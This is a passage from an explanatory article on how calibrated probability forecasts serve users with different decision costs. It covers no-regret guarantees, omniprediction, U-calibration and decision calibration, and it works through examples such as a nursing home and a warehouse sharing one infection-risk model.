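3. This is also the expected cost that someone who believed the forecast would calculate. That person chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, so no other action would have cost less on those days.
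4. The same is true of every other forecast value, and therefore of all the days together.

If $a^*(p)$ is the best action when the probability is $p$, and $r(p)$ is any other rule for turning forecasts into actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(a^*(p),\,y)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(r(p),\,y)]$$

So users cannot gain by systematically remapping the forecasts, for example by treating every 20% as 30%. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Their second guarantee, "no surprises", is that users' average loss matches the average they calculated in advance. It follows from the third step.

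The guarantee covers only decision rules that use the forecast alone. A doctor who knows something about the patient that the model ignored may do better by departing from the forecast. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it may reassure a hospital that treats thousands of patients, but it doesn't apply to any individual patient.

Calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Users can't gain by adjusting the forecast, because it already matches the overall frequency of rain. But someone who relies on it will make the same decision every day, which they could have done knowing only that frequency.

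### One forecast for two workplaces

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a nursing home and a warehouse use the same model to predict which workers have an infection and decide whom to send home. Either workplace loses one shift when it sends a healthy worker home. Letting an infected worker stay does as much harm as losing 19 shifts at the nursing home, but only one at the warehouse. The decision threshold, the infection risk above which a worker should be sent home, is therefore 5% at the nursing home and 50% at the warehouse. Each workplace has 400 workers, in four groups of 100 with infection risks of 2%, 10%, 40% and 70%.

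The table compares a model that reports all four risks with models that can give only one or two different forecasts. Costs are measured in shifts.

| Forecasts for the four groups | Average squared error | Nursing home's cost | Warehouse's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40%, 70% | 0.140 | 218 | 82 |
| 2%, then 40% for the rest | 0.185 | 218 | 122 |
| 6% for two groups, 55% for two | 0.152 | 278 | 102 |
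| 17% for three groups, then 70% | 0.160 | 278 | 82 |
| 30.5% for everyone | 0.212 | 278 | 122 |

Every model in the table is perfectly calibrated. The model that reports all four risks serves both workplaces as well as possible, and its developers didn't need to know either threshold. With the model that gives everyone the base rate, the nursing home sends everyone home and the warehouse sends nobody home.

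The models with two forecasts show that calibration does not determine which groups a model separates. The nursing home needs to separate the lowest-risk group from the others, and the warehouse the highest-risk group. Of the three ways to divide the groups into a lower-risk and a higher-risk set, the one with the lowest squared error does neither. It doesn't help the nursing home, which still sends everyone home, and it leads the warehouse to send home a group with a 40% risk.

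### Competing with a model built for each user

*Omniprediction*, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a stronger requirement that rules out uninformative forecasts. It starts with a list of possible users, each with a loss $\ell$, and a set $H$ of benchmark rules that turn features into actions. A model $p$ is an *omnipredictor* if acting on its forecasts is nearly as good for every user as the benchmark rule that is best for that user:

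$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*_\ell(p(x)),\,y)] \le \min_{h \in H}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),\,y)] + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the benchmark rules for the two workplaces are all those that send home everyone above some dividing line between the groups. With a model that merges the two middle groups and forecasts 2%, 25% and 70%, the nursing home would lose 218 shifts and the warehouse 82. These losses match those of the best rule for each workplace, although no single rule is best for both. If there were a third workplace with a threshold of 30%, the model would also have to separate the two middle groups.

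Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, set out a short argument for how a model can achieve this without being perfect. Imagine a world in which the model's probabilities are exactly right. In that world, acting on them is at least as good as any benchmark rule. Now suppose that two things are true of the real world:

- Each user's average cost of acting on the forecasts is within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the imaginary world.
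- Each benchmark rule's average cost is also within $\varepsilon$ of its value there.

Then no benchmark rule can beat the forecasts by more than $2\varepsilon$ in the real world. The first condition is a mild form of calibration, which the base-rate model meets. The second, *multiaccuracy*, requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated with the outputs of the benchmark rules. The base-rate model fails it because one of those rules singles out the group with a 2% risk, for which a forecast of 30.5% is far too high.

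Omniprediction used to require far more data than training for one user. The 2021 method relied on *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups. A later method needed only ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy, but the number of past cases it required to reach error $\varepsilon$ grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for minimizing a single loss. Halving the error therefore took 1,024 times as much data instead of four times.

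Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the amount of data required to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ for yes-or-no events and a very broad family of losses, so serving many users takes essentially no more data than serving one. However, their models made some random choices, so two identical people could get different forecasts. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed the randomness while increasing the data required by at most logarithmic factors. It also matched the known minimum for multicalibration, about $1/\varepsilon^3$, so omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration. Computation may still be a problem, because the method of Okoroafor and colleagues repeatedly calls a routine that finds the best benchmark rule for a given dataset, and for some sets of rules no fast routine exists.

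These results assume that past and future cases come from the same population. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) drop that assumption and let cases arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the forecaster. They prove that no forecaster can then serve every user whose losses are bounded, even when the comparison is with only two simple benchmark rules. For some user, the average extra loss stays at least a twelfth of the largest possible loss, however long the forecaster learns. Their proof uses coin flips as outcomes, and they choose the user's threshold after the flips so that one of the benchmark rules was right every time.

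The forecaster can succeed if the penalties change gradually with the forecast, as squared error and log loss do. The total extra loss over $T$ rounds then grows only as $T^{1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shrinks toward zero. The forecaster can also succeed with a finite list of users whose losses are bounded. A forecaster who can name the likely thresholds in advance can therefore do much better than one who must prepare for any threshold.

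### Weaker guarantees for every user

The two prostate cancer models showed that a model with a better Brier score can lead to worse decisions for a particular user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a user can even do worse than by relying on the base rate. The paper's example can be applied to the fruit grower, who heats the orchard when the chance of frost is above 10%. Suppose there is frost on half of all nights, and a forecaster always says either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for forecasting the base rate of 50% every night. But a grower who trusts the forecaster leaves the heaters off on one frosty night in five, and the decision loss averages $1,000 a night. With a forecast of 50%, the grower would heat every night, and the decision loss would average $500.

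*U-calibration error* is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could have gained by acting on the base rate instead of the forecasts. If it is small, every such user does at least about as well with the forecasts as with the base rate. It is easy to estimate, because checking only users who have a single threshold gives its value to within a factor of two.

The main advantage of U-calibration is that its error can grow more slowly than the usual calibration error, which adds up the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. A forecaster who learns as events unfold and assumes nothing about how they arise can keep total U-calibration error over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, which is also the best possible rate for a single known user. The usual calibration error must grow at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$ in the worst case.

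U-calibration uses a weak benchmark. Always forecasting the base rate gives no U-calibration error. A forecaster who says 25% on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day also has none, even though someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 20% will carry it every day and not need it on half of them.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the *calibration decision loss* as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when that forecast was given. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The forecasts are off by an average of 20 percentage points, but someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts lead to the same actions. Someone with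 a threshold of 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on the days with a forecast of 40%, when the actual 20% chance of rain doesn't justify it. The calibration decision loss is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Hu and Wu show that the measure lies between the square of the average gap and twice the average gap. They also give an algorithm that makes the measure shrink nearly as fast as U-calibration error, so a forecaster can protect users against every remapping with almost no slowdown.

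Checking a finished forecaster is harder. Suppose a perfectly calibrated one gives probabilities between a third and two-thirds, to many decimal places. Each value will appear only once in the records, so someone could later replace each forecast with that day's outcome. Compared with those replacements, the forecaster will look bad no matter how many days the records cover. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* to show that no measure can both protect users who act on the exact forecast and reliably show that a calibrated forecaster is calibrated.

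One solution is to have users round each forecast before acting on it. The same values then come up repeatedly, and a sample can show whether they are right. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead consider only remappings that preserve the order of the forecasts, which also makes the measure possible to estimate. They show that isotonic regression, a common correction method that fits the best such remapping, does about as well as any other order-preserving remapping for every proper scoring rule at once. A modeller can therefore correct the forecasts once for all users, as long as the model ranks cases in the right order.

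### More outcomes and constraints

Forecasts with more than two possible outcomes are much harder to calibrate. A skin-disease model may give a probability for each of seven conditions. It is fully calibrated only if, among all patients who received the same seven probabilities, each condition occurs as often as forecast. Few patients will share a forecast, and the data required grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Calibrating each condition separately is feasible, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that it can leave some users with large losses.

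In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) require of forecasts only what users with a limited number of actions need. A model has *decision calibration* for users with up to $K$ actions if each of them can correctly calculate from its forecasts the average loss of their own decision rule and of any other such user's rule. Users then can't reduce their average loss by following a rule meant for someone with different losses, and they know in advance what their average loss will be. The data required grows only polynomially with $K$ and the number of outcomes, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that there is no efficient way to guarantee this property in general. Zhao and colleagues use an approximation that they can optimize with gradient descent.

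They tested it on a neural network that classifies skin lesions, with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions. The correction brought the losses that users would have expected closer to the losses they would have incurred, but improved the decisions only slightly. The benefits were smaller on a set of everyday images with up to 1,000 categories. A constant forecast of the base rates would also meet the definition, so the method starts from an existing model and avoids increasing its squared error.

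Omniprediction also extends to more outcomes, but it can then need much more data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compete with linear rules. With two or three outcomes, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough to reach error $\varepsilon$. With $K \geq 4$ outcomes, the paper's general method needs about $1/\varepsilon^{K-1}$, so halving the error with ten outcomes would take 512 times as much data. The paper shows that $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for some special sets of features, but whether it is enough in general is an open question.

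When the outcome is a number, a calibrated forecast of its mean isn't enough for users like the festival stall, whose costs aren't linear in the outcome. Forecasting extra quantities, such as the chance that demand exceeds each possible order, can sometimes make such costs linear. But *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that the number of extra quantities can grow exponentially with the number of things being forecast.

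Users may also face limits that apply over time, such as an annual budget. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) extends omniprediction with constraints to users with their own sets of actions. According to the paper, earlier work had dealt only with fairness between groups. In *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) compare each user with a sequence of actions that may change from round to round. One public forecast can give all users good results by this standard while their average constraint violations shrink toward zero. Users don't have to keep track of anything, since each solves the current round's problem as if the forecast were right.

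### When the model has to stay simple

As the snow example showed, a limited model can't be accurate everywhere, and where it most needs to be accurate can differ between users. In the 2021 paper, Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, in which the chance of an event is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. The slope of the best straight line for separating predicted events from non-events depends on how bad a missed event is relative to a false alarm. Recalibrating a model fitted for one user doesn't help another, because it changes the probabilities attached to the model's scores but not the slope of the line. For this reason, an omnipredictor generally has to be more complex than the rules it is compared with.

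Bateni and colleagues found that the extra complexity can be small. For yes-or-no events, one weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability by a suitable curve, can compete with the best linear rule for every loss in a large family. But the linear rules in their benchmark use the weighted sum directly as the action, rather than comparing it with a threshold as in the example above. With $K$ outcomes and at least $K-1$ features, a model may need $K-1$ such sums. They prove that, in the worst case, using fewer leaves some user worse off than with a rule made for that user.

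So a general forecast can serve each user as well as a specialized one if its developers can make the model complex enough. If they can't, perhaps because staff have to apply it from a printed chart, they need to know who will use it. Suppose the nursing home and the warehouse must share a chart with only two risk levels. With the chart that has the lowest squared error, they would lose 380 shifts in total. They would lose 360 with a chart that separates out the highest-risk group and 340 with one that separates out the lowest-risk group, even though this last chart has the highest squared error of the three.
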